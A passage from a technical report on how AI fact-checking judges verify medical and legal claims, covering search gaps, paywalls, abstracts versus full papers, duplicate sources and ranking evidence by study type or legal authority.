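Suppose a chatbot says that people with a rare kidney disease can safely take a certain drug at half the usual dose, and the judge finds nothing about it. A trial in a subscription journal may report this, nobody may have studied the question, or the chatbot may have invented the advice. The label "no evidence" fits all three cases, but each calls for a different response.

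| What has happened | Typical signs | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists, but the judge can't read it | A catalogue entry or abstract without the full text, a login page, a blocked request | Give no verdict, name the document and pass the claim to someone with access |
| Nobody has studied the question | Related studies but none on the point, or a review that says evidence is lacking | Label the claim "no evidence", and flag it if the answer presents it as established |
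| The chatbot invented the claim | A named case, trial or guideline is missing from a register that should list it | Flag the claim as a probable invention, and say which registers it searched |

The judge should first check whether the collection holds the document but the search missed it. This happens easily in narrow fields. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2026) tested searches for research on *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba. A paper about its gene pkaC may mention only the protein that the gene encodes, so adding alternative gene and protein names to the queries found more of the right papers. More complex ranking methods sometimes made the results worse. For a claim about a protein called DymA, a plain keyword search ranked the right paper second, but a small ranking model moved it down to 60th. The model's top choice covered the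 same parts of the cell but not DymA.

An empty search is stronger evidence against a claim when the collection searched is more complete. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 legal citations and invents 70 of them, which is close to the rate reported earlier for GPT-5.1. If a database lacks 10% of genuine cases, searches will fail for the 70 invented cases and for 93 genuine ones, so only 43% of the failed searches point to an invented case. If the database lacks 1% of genuine cases, 88% do. In general, if r is the share of citations that are invented and m is the share of genuine ones missing from the database, the chance that a failed search means the citation is invented is r/(r + (1 − r)m).

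Scientific citations are relatively easy to check because large free indexes list most papers, including those behind paywalls. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had ten models write citations from memory and looked them up in three such indexes. Another model then searched the web for 75 of the citations that had no good match and found that 8 were real. Calling a citation fabricated because it has no good match in any of the three indexes would therefore be wrong about one time in ten, at least where fabricated citations are as common as they were here (11% to 57%, depending on the model).

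This reasoning works only when the claim names something a register should list. With vague advice such as "Close monitoring may help", a judge can't reliably tell whether the claim was invented or just hasn't been studied. In either case, it should label the claim "no evidence" and ask where it came from.

### Genuine cases missing from a free database

A citation missing from a judge's database may still be correct. In the legal citation test described earlier, Liu and colleagues found 132 correct citations in the test excerpts that returned nothing when looked up in CourtListener, the free database that the judges used. The published recall figures imply that the same excerpts contain only 31 invented citations. A judge that treated every failed lookup as a fabrication would wrongly flag about four correct citations for each invented one it caught.

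Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the 132 genuine citations as fabricated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better because it went on to search CourtListener or the web more broadly, which confirmed 40 of the citations. It left 33 undecided, which was right because a person with a subscription could settle most of them in minutes.

Liu and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the weaker models' false alarms to such gaps. The share was probably smaller for Gemini, which wrongly flagged 87 of the missing citations but raised roughly 1,000 false alarms overall. Even if it flagged some of the 87 more than once, for example for the name and the holding, most of its false alarms probably had other causes.

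Page numbers are a separate problem. Of the decisions the judges retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. That helps explain why even GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of the wrong page references, although Gemini did much worse with the same database. A judge can't check a page reference against an unnumbered copy, so it should mark that part of the citation as unchecked and still give a verdict on the rest.

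Searching harder can also use up the judge's steps. GPT-5 repeated a citation lookup in 39.7% of the excerpts, often after the first attempt had found nothing, and it ran out of steps in 29.5%. It would help if the judge stopped after two or three different sources had returned nothing, recorded which ones it had tried, and moved on.

Paying for access solves much of this for law firms, but not for people who represent themselves. The American federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per search. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, which the country's law societies fund and run. It covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. One Ontario tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". If a chatbot cites a Canadian decision from 2015 that isn't there, an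 AI judge has good reason to suspect the chatbot invented it. A failed search is much weaker evidence for a decision from 1985. Liu and colleagues didn't test any AI judges on Canadian cases, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### What an abstract leaves out

In medicine and science, a judge can often read a paper's abstract but not the paper. An abstract usually gives the main result but tends to leave out the details that decide whether a claim applies to a particular person. For example, a trial's abstract might report that a drug lowered blood pressure by an average of 8 points. The full paper might show that people over 75 didn't benefit, that one in ten patients fainted, and that the researchers excluded anyone with kidney disease. A chatbot could recommend the drug to an 80-year-old with failing kidneys, and the abstract would seem to support that advice.

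Wang and colleagues measured how often abstracts lack the detail needed to check a claim. They compared claims that curators had written about *Dictyostelium* genes with the abstracts of the papers the curators cited. Across 1,857 claim-paper pairs, the abstract supported the whole claim in 44%, supported only its core in 35%, and was insufficient in 21%. For example, one claim was that pkaC activity peaks at 20 hours of development, but the abstract described the study only in broad terms. A language model helped assign these labels, and the percentages may differ for patient questions because curators of gene databases record finer details than most chatbots do.

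Abstracts can also be wrong about their own papers. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* covers 17 earlier reviews and surveys of biomedical research, found through searches up to 2016. The share of abstracts inconsistent with the full report ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 39%. Many inconsistencies were minor, and reporting may have improved since.

The measured gain from reading full papers is small. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that checks whether a cited paper supports a claim. The judge reads the abstract first and opens the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the matter. It needed the full text for 33% of claims and scored 86.7% overall, 4.5 points above the best judge that read only abstracts. The test had just 91 claims, so the gain amounts to about four claims. Some of the gain may also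 come from using different models for the two stages.

The test makes the value of full text hard to measure because annotators labelled each claim against the abstract alone. If the full paper supports a claim that the abstract doesn't mention, the test's label is still "not enough information", and a judge that reads the paper and accepts the claim is marked wrong.

A judge that reads the abstract first also stops once the abstract seems to support a claim, so it would never find the fainting patients or the missing benefit in people over 75. The test can't detect such misses. Some models also accept claims too early. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only abstracts, it accepted 34% of the claims that the abstract didn't settle. GPT-5.4 was more cautious and sent 33% of the supported claims on for further checking. For claims about doses, harms or particular groups of patients, a judge should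 open the full text even when the abstract seems to support them.

How useful full text is depends on the model. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) compares models reading whole papers with the same models reading only abstracts. DeepSeek R1, one of the better models at the time, was 4.8% more accurate with whole papers. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts, by as much as 24.8%, apparently because they handled long documents poorly. Current models handle long texts better, so the risk is mainly with small, cheap judges.

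Cost and access further limit the benefit of reading full papers. *Affinage* (2026), a system that summarises what researchers know about each human gene, could obtain the full text of only about 46% of the papers it cited. Access varies between collections, and Sadeghi and colleagues reached 80.8% of their papers. In *Affinage*, reading the available full texts produced 16.2% more findings and made the reading stage about 15 times as expensive, but an AI judge rated the resulting summaries no better overall. This doesn't show that abstracts are enough for fact checking, because a judge may need a minor finding to reject a claim even if a summary can leave it out.

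### How closed access skews a search

The clearest measurement of how much a library login helps comes from weather research. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tools could find every article that mentions the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. An earlier review by hand had found 102. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, ran the same search with and without the University of Manchester's subscriptions.

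| | Without login | With login |
|---|---|---|
| Articles found by Codex | 42 of 102 | 82 of 102 |
| Articles found by Claude Code | 15 of 102 | 79 of 102 |
| Codex: share found, before 2000 | 28% | 72% |
| Codex: share found, 2020 onwards | 59% | 74% |
| Claude Code: share found, before 2000 | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Code: share found, 2020 onwards | 33% | 93% |

Without the login, both agents missed more than half of the articles, and the ones they found tended to be recent. A judge without such a login might miss older studies that established a fact or first cast doubt on it.

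An AI judge can miss free articles as well as paywalled ones. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so the agent found none of the society's 11 articles before login. Codex got through and found 8. One journal's older articles are online only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. Web of Science, a subscription index, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar returned 183.

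The experiment covers one topic with one run per condition, and it tests finding articles rather than judging claims. A judge rarely needs all 102 articles. If several papers report the same result, it needs access to only one of them, so the share of verdicts it loses would probably be smaller than the share of articles it can't open. The loss would be greater in fields with few papers, where a closed paper may be the only evidence.

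Chatbots also tend to cite open sources. In Naser's experiment, between 77.3% and 91.8% of each model's genuine citations were free to read. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) puts the open share of biomedical papers at about 50 to 55%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Naser also asked about engineering, climate science and AI, and the models tended to cite famous papers. *Peer-reviewed by human experts* reports that 52 of the 62 citations in one AI-written review of exercise research led to open sources.

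If a chatbot mostly cites open papers, a judge can usually open the citation and check it. But a paper that contradicts the claim may be closed, so a judge limited to open sources can confirm a citation more easily than it can discover that the claim is false.

Developers can gain access to closed sources by licensing them. The medical search tool OpenEvidence has made agreements with the publishers of two leading medical journals, according to AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI ‘that cannot hallucinate’*. The article also reports an expert's concern that basing answers purely on two journal groups could introduce bias, so a developer who licenses a few prestigious journals should keep the open literature in the collection too.

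### Questions that no trial will answer

Better access doesn't help when no study exists, and much sound medical practice has never been tested in a trial. No ethics committee would let researchers test pressing on heavily bleeding wounds by randomly leaving half the patients without it. Randomly assigning pregnant women to drink alcohol would be unethical too, so advice against it rests on observational studies and knowledge of how alcohol affects a fetus. Other trials never happen because the disease is too rare, or because no company would profit from testing an old, cheap drug. The experts who found no relevant abstracts for most Reddit health claims searched only randomised trials.

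A judge whose collection contains only trials would label all this advice "no evidence", and under a broad flagging rule it would count good advice as an error. The collection therefore also needs clinical guidelines, textbooks, official drug information and observational studies. The judge should also report what kind of evidence it found. For example, guidelines support the advice "Press firmly on the wound", but the judge should flag the claim "Trials show that pressing on the wound saves lives" if there are no such trials.

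Law has unanswered questions too, because courts rule only on disputes brought to them. If no court has decided a point, the right answer is that the law is unsettled. An answer that begins "courts have held" is wrong, even if its prediction of how a court would rule seems reasonable.

### A fixed medical collection against the web

Huang and colleagues tested whether a judge should search as much as possible, using the 86 clinician-confirmed errors in MedExpert. GPT-5.4 was the judge, and only a verdict of "refuted" counted as a flag. The precision figures are estimates from the published recall and F1.

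| Collection | Errors caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed medical collection | 22 | 25.6% | 56% |
| Google Scholar | 13 | 15.1% | 57% |
| General Google search | 15 | 17.4% | 52% |
| Both Google searches together | 13 | 15.1% | 52% |

The web searches caught fewer errors, and merging them didn't help. Precision hardly changed, but the judge flagged fewer sentences, between 23 and 29 compared with 39. Possibly the chatbots learned from similar web pages, so a search finds the same loose wording that misled them, but this is a guess. With only 86 errors, some of the difference could also be chance. Still, the results give no reason to expect a larger collection to catch more errors.

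A study of neurology questions suggests that limiting web search to trustworthy sites can work. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025), Masanneck, Epping and colleagues put 130 questions to three models from Perplexity, a company that sells AI search. Each model answered every question four times searching the whole web and four times searching only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which search had produced them.

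| Model | Correct answers, whole web | Correct answers, two sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The weakest model gained the most, and it gave about a third fewer plainly wrong answers. The two stronger models gained by turning partly correct answers into correct ones, while their share of wrong answers barely changed. This difference matters when applying the result to judges, whose main job is to catch errors. The study tested only how well models answer questions, and included no judges.

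The setup also favoured the restricted search. The researchers had written the questions from the Academy's guidelines, which its own sites publish, so the two sites were almost certain to contain the answer. No similar pair of sites covers MedExpert's claims. Huang and colleagues do seem to have tried authoritative domains such as .edu, .gov and .org in their general Google search, but these domains cover millions of pages, including hospitals' pages for patients. Limiting a search to the two sites that publish the relevant guidelines narrows it much more.

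A judge can match each claim to its governing source before it searches. For a question about treating epilepsy in the United States, it would start with the Academy's guidelines. If they don't address the claim, it would search the wider medical literature and record that it did. A claim isn't refuted just because a guideline doesn't mention it, and one country's guideline shouldn't decide a claim about treatment in another. Without the wider search, restricting the judge to a few sites would mostly replace bad evidence with no evidence.

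### Drug and disease databases

Some medical facts are easier to check in a database than in prose. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between two items, such as a drug and a condition it can cause. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, use one as a second check on a judge that reads retrieved passages:

1. A model turns each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen, may cause, stomach bleeding".
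2. The judge reads the passages and estimates the probability, p, that they support the claim.
3. The system looks up the two items in the database and gives the claim a plausibility score, s, between 0 and 1.
4. If p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, the system combines them. Otherwise it keeps p.

The system combines the scores by converting each into log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) and taking a weighted average. In the researchers' example, a chatbot says that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages don't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction, so the score based on them is 0.93. The database score is 0.05 and the combined score is 0.18, so the system rejects the claim. Given these numbers, the database score must have about three-quarters of the weight.

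The rule can only lower the judge's confidence in a claim, which suits a system meant to catch errors. It applied to 12.3% of the claims that the system could link to the database.

Gaps in a database can lead to false contradictions. Ji and colleagues compared DRKG, a database built for finding new uses for existing drugs, with BioPortal, a much broader collection of medical vocabularies. DRKG covered 62.7% of the pairs of items in the claims, and BioPortal 94.2%. In one model's answers, the share of claims labelled as contradicted rose from 14.6% to 27.3% with DRKG, but was 13.5% with BioPortal. The researchers attribute the false contradictions to the model labelling claims that DRKG doesn't cover as contradicted, the same mistake that Gemini made with CourtListener.

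The pattern isn't as consistent as they suggest. For another model's answers, using DRKG cut the share of contradicted claims from 20.7% to 10.4%. The system also scored matches differently across the databases and used the rule in step 4 only for BioPortal, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

It is also unclear whether the BioPortal database makes verdicts more accurate. Ji and colleagues report that, where adding it changed the verdict, human annotators agreed with the new verdict 69.8% of the time and with the old one 63.4%. These figures can't both describe only the changed verdicts, because they add up to more than 100% and an annotator can't agree with two opposite verdicts on the same claim. They may describe a larger sample. The breakdown by subject is more plausible. Among the changed verdicts, the new verdict was right in 72% of those on drug side effects, but adding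 the database made the verdict worse in 23% of those on general lifestyle advice. It makes sense to consult such a database for side effects, interactions and reasons not to prescribe a drug, but not for other claims.

### Choosing and documenting a collection

*Data management in literature reviews* recommends recording which journals a search covers, which parts of a document it can search, and how it reached paywalled content. A judge needs the same record, because nobody can interpret "no evidence" without knowing where the judge looked. A developer can build that record while choosing the collection:

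1. List the sources that govern the claims, such as national guidelines, official drug information or the decisions of a particular court, and confirm that the judge can open them.
2. Ask experts for about 100 documents they would rely on, including old and obscure ones. Count how many the judge can find and how many it can read in full. If it can read 80, the true share is probably between 71% and 87%.
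3. Write down the dates and publishers covered, the date of the last update, and whether the search reads full texts, abstracts or only titles.
4. Use subscriptions where the licence allows automated reading, and log every page that blocks the judge.
5. Test the judge on genuine documents that the collection lacks, mixed with invented ones, and count how often it calls a genuine document fake.
6. Have the judge save, for each claim, the sources it tried and whether it read the full text, an abstract or nothing.
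7. Compare any larger or more restricted collection with the current one on the same expert-labelled claims before switching.

The person who takes over can also use the saved record to see where to start. For example, the AI judge may have noted that it found no evidence in 30 million passages, and that one trial from 1998 looks relevant but only its abstract is free. A clinician with a library login can then check the full paper in five minutes.

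## Weighing the sources that come back

A judge can have the right document and still give the wrong verdict. GPT-5.4 did this with orthostatic hypotension, the blood-pressure condition that a chatbot had treated as another name for dizziness on standing. The Google search for that verdict returned nine results, seven of which describe the condition as low or falling blood pressure, including one from StatPearls, which is also part of the medical collection. GPT-5.4 relied instead on the hospital page with the diagnosis in brackets and on two pages that mention dizziness as a symptom.

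The judge found evidence that agreed with the claim and gave too little weight to the rest. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for a similar fault in the judges' written reasoning. According to its labels, GPT-5.4 ignored relevant passages in 3.2% of its verdicts and Mistral Small 3 in 20.6%. These figures are uncertain because Claude and the human annotators agreed poorly on how the judges had chosen their evidence (kappa 0.26).

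### What makes a passage usable

Claude also graded 200 passages from each retriever on five points. Few passed on all five, as reported earlier, and the breakdown shows which points they failed. MedCPT is the specialist medical retriever, and the middle column is for a retriever that merges four search methods.

| | MedCPT | Four methods merged | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: covers exactly what the claim is about | 36.5% | 53% | 56.5% |
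| Scope: matches the claim's patients and circumstances | 7.5% | 13.5% | 27% |
| Trustworthiness: comes from a reliable kind of source | 38% | 72% | 53.5% |
| Direction: clearly backs or contradicts the claim | 18.5% | 30% | 42% |
| Chunking: has enough surrounding text to make sense | 96.5% | 91% | 95.5% |
| Good on all five | 2% | 11% | 14.5% |
| Errors GPT-5.4 caught with these passages, out of 86 | 17 | 16 | 22 |

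Scope was the weakest point for all three. The merged retriever found the most reliable sources by a wide margin, yet GPT-5.4 caught no more errors with it than with MedCPT. The differences in errors caught are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that reliable sources about the wrong patients help much.

The trustworthiness grade is also crude. Guidelines, textbooks, systematic reviews and large trials count as reliable, while small studies, case reports and opinion pieces don't. For the claim that uterine rupture "can pose serious risks" to mother and baby, a Swedish study of 300,200 women counted as reliable, and a review of 67 ruptures at one hospital didn't. Yet 67 cases are enough to show that rupture *can* be dangerous, even if they are too few to show how often it happens. The 2% and 14.5% therefore probably understate how many passages a careful judge could use.

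The five people who checked Claude's grades labelled ten passages each. They mostly agreed with Claude, but each passage had only one human label, so the check can't show how often people would disagree with one another.

### More evidence, more "supported" verdicts

As noted earlier, switching from MedCPT to Qwen3 mainly led GPT-5.4 to accept more claims. The approximate counts for the 677 claims in the rechecked MedExpert subset show the size of the change:

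| Label | With MedCPT | With Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 440 | 530 |
| Refuted | 34 | 48 |
| No evidence | 176 | 54 |
| Conflicting evidence | 27 | 45 |

Much of this could be progress, because most claims in chatbot answers are true and a better search should turn many "no evidence" verdicts into "supported" ones. Qwen3's passages were also more than twice as likely to clearly support or contradict the claim. The judge caught five more errors and raised only about four more false alarms.

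But "supported" was a weak label with either retriever. If 2% of MedCPT's passages are good on all five points, a set of ten contains 0.2 such passages on average, so at most 20% of sets can contain one. GPT-5.4 still labelled 65% of claims "supported", so at least 45% of all claims must then have received that label without a fully good passage. The 2% is only four passages out of 200, and if the true rate were 5%, the minimum would fall to 15%. Some of those verdicts were surely right, since several partial passages can together provide decent support. With Qwen3, good passages are common enough that most sets could contain one.

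Even with Qwen3, GPT-5.4 labeled 38 confirmed errors as fully "supported", which gives false reassurance. The published figures don't show how many of the roughly 90 additional "supported" verdicts were in sentences with these errors. A developer who changes retrievers can find out by having a clinician review the claims whose labels changed. At six minutes per claim, 90 claims would take nine hours.

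### Relevant but too weak

A passage can come from a good source, cover the right patients and still not justify the claim. For example, a 12-week trial might find that people taking a drug had fewer headaches. That result is equally relevant to "The drug can reduce headaches over three months" and "The drug provides lasting relief from headaches", but it supports only the first.

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) introduces a test of this problem called ForceBench. It has 198 pairs of claims, and both claims in a pair come with the same evidence, but one is stronger in one specific respect. A judge should give the stronger claim a lower support rating, because the evidence hasn't changed. When the instructions asked only whether the evidence supported the claim, the AI judges failed to do this on 47.2% of pairs. Simple programs that count overlapping words failed less often, on 32.8% to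 36.4% of pairs.

Asking the judges whether the evidence was strong enough to justify the wording cut their failure rate to 24.5%. This is a large gain from a change that takes almost no extra effort, and any search-backed judge should include the question. The remaining failures were on pairs designed to be difficult, and the rate could be much lower in ordinary answers, where many claims don't go beyond their evidence.

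### Two papers from one trial

A clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and later papers on side effects or longer-term results. These papers may all support a claim, but they describe the same patients, so they aren't independent tests of the treatment. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models account for this overlap when they combine evidence.

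The researchers built 14 sets of materials, which they call clinical families. Each has a fixed medical claim, some initial evidence, and passages to add to that evidence. Before running any models, they used trial registration numbers and publication records to establish which papers came from the same trial. Some families test only whether a model notices this relationship. Others test whether it notices that new evidence concerns different patients or contradicts the claim.

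In one family, the claim is that erenumab reduces migraine frequency compared with placebo in adults with episodic migraine. The initial evidence comes from the main report of a trial called STRIVE. There are two papers to add: a later analysis of STRIVE, and the main report of a separate trial called ARISE. The models did two tasks, with no memory of one while doing the other:

- **Recognising the independent trial:** The model saw both new papers and chose the one that added independent evidence. GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in 10 of 10 calls, five with the papers in each order.
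- **Combining the evidence:** The model saw the initial evidence with one new paper, rated the support for the claim and recorded whether the new paper was independent corroboration. GPT-5.5 counted the later STRIVE analysis as independent in 5 of 5 calls.

GPT-5.5 had the same results in two other families, on asthma and kidney disease. In all 45 control calls, where the added passage was an exact repeat or there was nothing new, it correctly reported a duplicate or no change.

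Krishna and colleagues describe this as a gap between recognising a relationship and using it. The instructions may explain part of the gap. Those for the recognition task include a rule that a follow-up or secondary analysis of the same study isn't independent. The plain instructions for combining evidence don't include this rule, so GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent" to mean a separate publication. In a later check on the kidney family, it stopped making the mistake once the researchers gave it the rule.

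Instructing GPT-5.5 to group papers by study also worked. The table shows how often each model in two later families counted a second paper from the same trial as independent, before and after that instruction.

| Model | HIV treatment | Lung cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | No valid answers | 5 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, then no valid answers |
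| Qwen3 4B | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |

After the change, GPT-5.5 still credited the independent trial in all ten calls, so it hadn't just become stricter about everything. The two smallest models did not follow the instruction, so a developer using a small model as the judge should group the papers in code before the judge sees them.

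The sample is very small. Only five of the 14 families test shared trials on their own, and repeated calls with the same text mostly measure how consistent a model is. Failures in all three original families are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 30%, and even that figure assumes the researchers picked the families at random, which they didn't. The grouped version also showed study labels that a judge may not have in practice.

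Miscounting the studies doesn't necessarily change the verdict, since one good trial can be enough to support a claim. The researchers measured whether the model miscounted studies but not whether it chose the wrong label. Miscounting matters most when the judge reports its confidence or when the answer includes a claim about the number of studies.

Systematic reviewers already deal with multiple reports of the same study. Krishna and colleagues cite the Cochrane Handbook, which tells reviewers to link all reports of a study while keeping the useful details from each. They also mention Aggregator, a 2020 tool that uses PubMed records to predict which articles come from the same trial. An AI judge could use such a tool when a paper gives no registration number.

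### When the same text appears twice

Search results can also repeat the same information. Two of the passages that helped GPT-5.4 reject the orthostatic hypotension claim came from different parts of one reference article and had almost identical wording. The repetition favoured the right verdict in this case, but websites copy mistakes from one another as easily as correct information.

In early work on how models weigh evidence, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) compared one document on each side of a question. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) extended this to groups of documents with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web passages. One experiment used 200 questions and gave four models up to ten passages, all opposing the model's original answer. The passages were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

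Different documents changed the models' answers in 63% to 68% of cases, and paraphrases of one document changed them in 70% to 77%. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents changed answers more often when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

Repetition may not explain all of this. The different documents were paragraphs taken from web pages, and some were poor evidence. One passage on whether diamond mining helps local economies is just an entry from a reference list. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so they may have been clearer and more consistently on topic.

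In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated repetition from other influences more carefully. They gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The researchers then gave the social media version extra weight in three ways and measured how far this moved the models from their original preference.

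| How the social media version appeared | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30 |
| Two users' identical tables, shown separately | 34 |
| One table, with two users named above it | 6 |

Showing one person's statement twice had almost as much effect as adding a second person, but naming a second person without repeating the text had little effect. In both setups that repeated the text, the models switched from the government's version to the social media version.

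An instruction to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training combined with an instruction about credibility worked better, cutting the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% in Gemma 3 4B, the only model the researchers trained. The experiments used models with at most 72 billion parameters, which chose an answer without reasoning first. Current judges that write out their reasoning may resist repetition better, but the researchers didn't test any.

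Based on the table, a simple precaution is for a judge's software to merge near-identical passages and show the text once, with every source that carries it listed above. Schuster and colleagues warn that duplicates are harder to find in real documents than in their tables, so some repetition will remain.

Naphade's results also give some support to searching for opposing evidence, as the section on queries recommends. When the models started with one passage on each side, they needed more evidence to change their answers. Paraphrases also lost their effect faster than different documents did for Llama 3.1 70B, though not consistently for the smaller models.

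It would be unwise to let an AI judge rank sources by its default preferences. Schuster and colleagues found that models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, but popularity is a poor guide to whether a source gives the right drug dose. Trusting institutions in general wouldn't have prevented the orthostatic hypotension mistake either, because the misleading page came from a respected hospital.

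### A procedure for medical evidence

Evidence-based medicine offers a better ranking, but models don't reliably follow it unprompted. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored models' reasoning on the five steps of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the whole process. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.7 out of 100 for asking, 48.5 for appraising and 14.6 for assessing. Training a small model, Qwen3 4B, on these steps raised its appraisal score from 26.1 to 48.5. The training rewarded the same criteria, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy the scorer. The model also answered more medical exam questions correctly, which is harder to explain that way.

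Most fact-checking systems skip appraisal altogether. The checker that Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) describe in *VerifAI* tests whether retrieved abstracts back a claim, without grading the studies behind them. They mention another system, VERIRAG, that assesses a study's methods first. A judge can do the same in six steps:

1. Set aside passages about a different condition, treatment, outcome or group of patients.
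2. Group the rest by study. A news story about a trial belongs with that trial, and so does an early draft of the same paper.
3. Rank the groups by the kind of evidence. For whether a treatment works, systematic reviews and the guidelines based on them come first, then randomised trials, observational studies, and finally case reports and opinion.
4. Look for weaknesses in the best studies, such as few participants or many who dropped out. A large, careful observational study can deserve more weight than a small, badly run trial.
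5. Ask whether the best evidence justifies the claim's exact wording.
6. Give the label, and state how many independent studies it rests on and of what kind.

The ranking in step 3 depends on the question. Trials are often too small to detect a rare side effect, so observational studies or even case reports may be the best evidence of harm. A judge also shouldn't count a systematic review as an extra study alongside the trials it includes.

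Suppose a chatbot writes, "Five studies show that erenumab stops migraines," and the search returns five documents. The first three below are real papers, and the last two are invented for the example.

| Document | Study | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Main STRIVE report | STRIVE | A randomised comparison with placebo |
| Later STRIVE analysis | STRIVE | More detail about the same patients |
| Main ARISE report | ARISE | A second randomised comparison |
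| Clinic's web page about STRIVE | STRIVE | Nothing new |
| Patient's blog | None | One person's experience |

A judge that counts documents would find five and accept the sentence. Grouping the documents leaves two trials and an anecdote. The trials support the claim that erenumab reduces how often adults with episodic migraine have attacks. "Stops migraines" is a much stronger claim, so the judge should flag it and suggest weaker wording that the evidence would support. The judge should mark "five studies" as "no evidence", because it has found only two and others may exist.

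### A procedure for legal authority

Law has a more formal ranking. A **binding** source is one the court must follow, such as a statute that applies to the case or a ruling by a higher court in the same system. A **persuasive** source is one the court may follow, such as a ruling from another state. **Secondary** sources, such as textbooks and law-firm articles, describe the law but don't make it. The judge should therefore:

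1. Identify the court that would decide the question, and whether federal or state law applies.
2. Mark each source as binding, persuasive or secondary for that court.
3. Find the passage in the ruling and check that it is part of the holding. A dissent or a remark the court didn't need to make isn't binding.
4. Trace each secondary source back to the rulings or statutes it describes, and group them together.
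5. Compare the claim with the binding sources first. Use persuasive sources only if these leave the question open.

A chatbot might tell someone with a case in a Texas federal court that a certain federal law lets them give notice by email. The documents in this example are invented, but the way they are ranked is real. Each federal appeals court covers a region, called a circuit, and Texas is in the Fifth Circuit.

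| Document | Backs the claim? | Rank in a Texas federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit ruling that email is enough | Yes | Persuasive |
| Four law-firm articles about that ruling | Yes | Secondary |
| Fifth Circuit ruling that notice must be on paper | No | Binding |

The judge should label the claim "refuted", even though five of the six documents back it. The four articles all describe one ruling, and the Texas court can't follow that ruling over a binding decision from its own appeals court, the Fifth Circuit. The same claim could be right for someone in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. Even if the Fifth Circuit had never ruled on the matter, "Texas courts must accept email" would be unsupported, because the evidence would justify only the weaker claim that another circuit has accepted it.

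A well-run medical study can sometimes outweigh one of a higher-ranking type, but in law no number of persuasive rulings can override a binding one. An instruction to "prefer authoritative sources" is too vague for either field. Both rankings work only if the source is still current, and neither shows how to resolve a disagreement between equally strong sources.

### Finding out what a verdict rests on

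Asking a judge which source mattered most doesn't reliably show what its verdict depended on. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right for only 26% of 200 questions. The passage a judge quotes is still useful because a person can read it, but the verdict may depend on something else.

A developer can use the same removal test on important claims. After the judge labels a claim "supported", the software removes every document from the study or ruling the judge quoted and runs the judge again. It should also run the judge with the documents in reverse order, because Naphade found that models gave slightly more weight to whatever came first. Checking all the MedExpert claims with GPT-5.4 cost about half a cent per claim, so two extra runs would add roughly a cent per claim.

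If the judge gives the same label without the quoted source, the verdict has other support, although that support may be weak passages or the judge's own memory. If the label changes to "no evidence", the verdict depends on that source alone. That may be enough if the source is a large trial or a binding ruling. If it is a hospital web page with a diagnosis in brackets, a clinician should read the page before anyone relies on the verdict.

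## Checking that guidance, papers and rulings are still current

The medical and legal rankings of evidence both put official guidelines and high-court rulings near the top. An outdated guideline or ruling keeps that rank unless the AI judge checks whether something has replaced it. It is usually well written, and many other documents cite it because it was right for years. A chatbot trained on those documents may repeat the old position, and a search for the chatbot's claim then returns the text it came from. The usual reasons to trust a source, such as its authority and its close match with the claim, then favour the wrong verdict.

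### Aspirin advice from 2016

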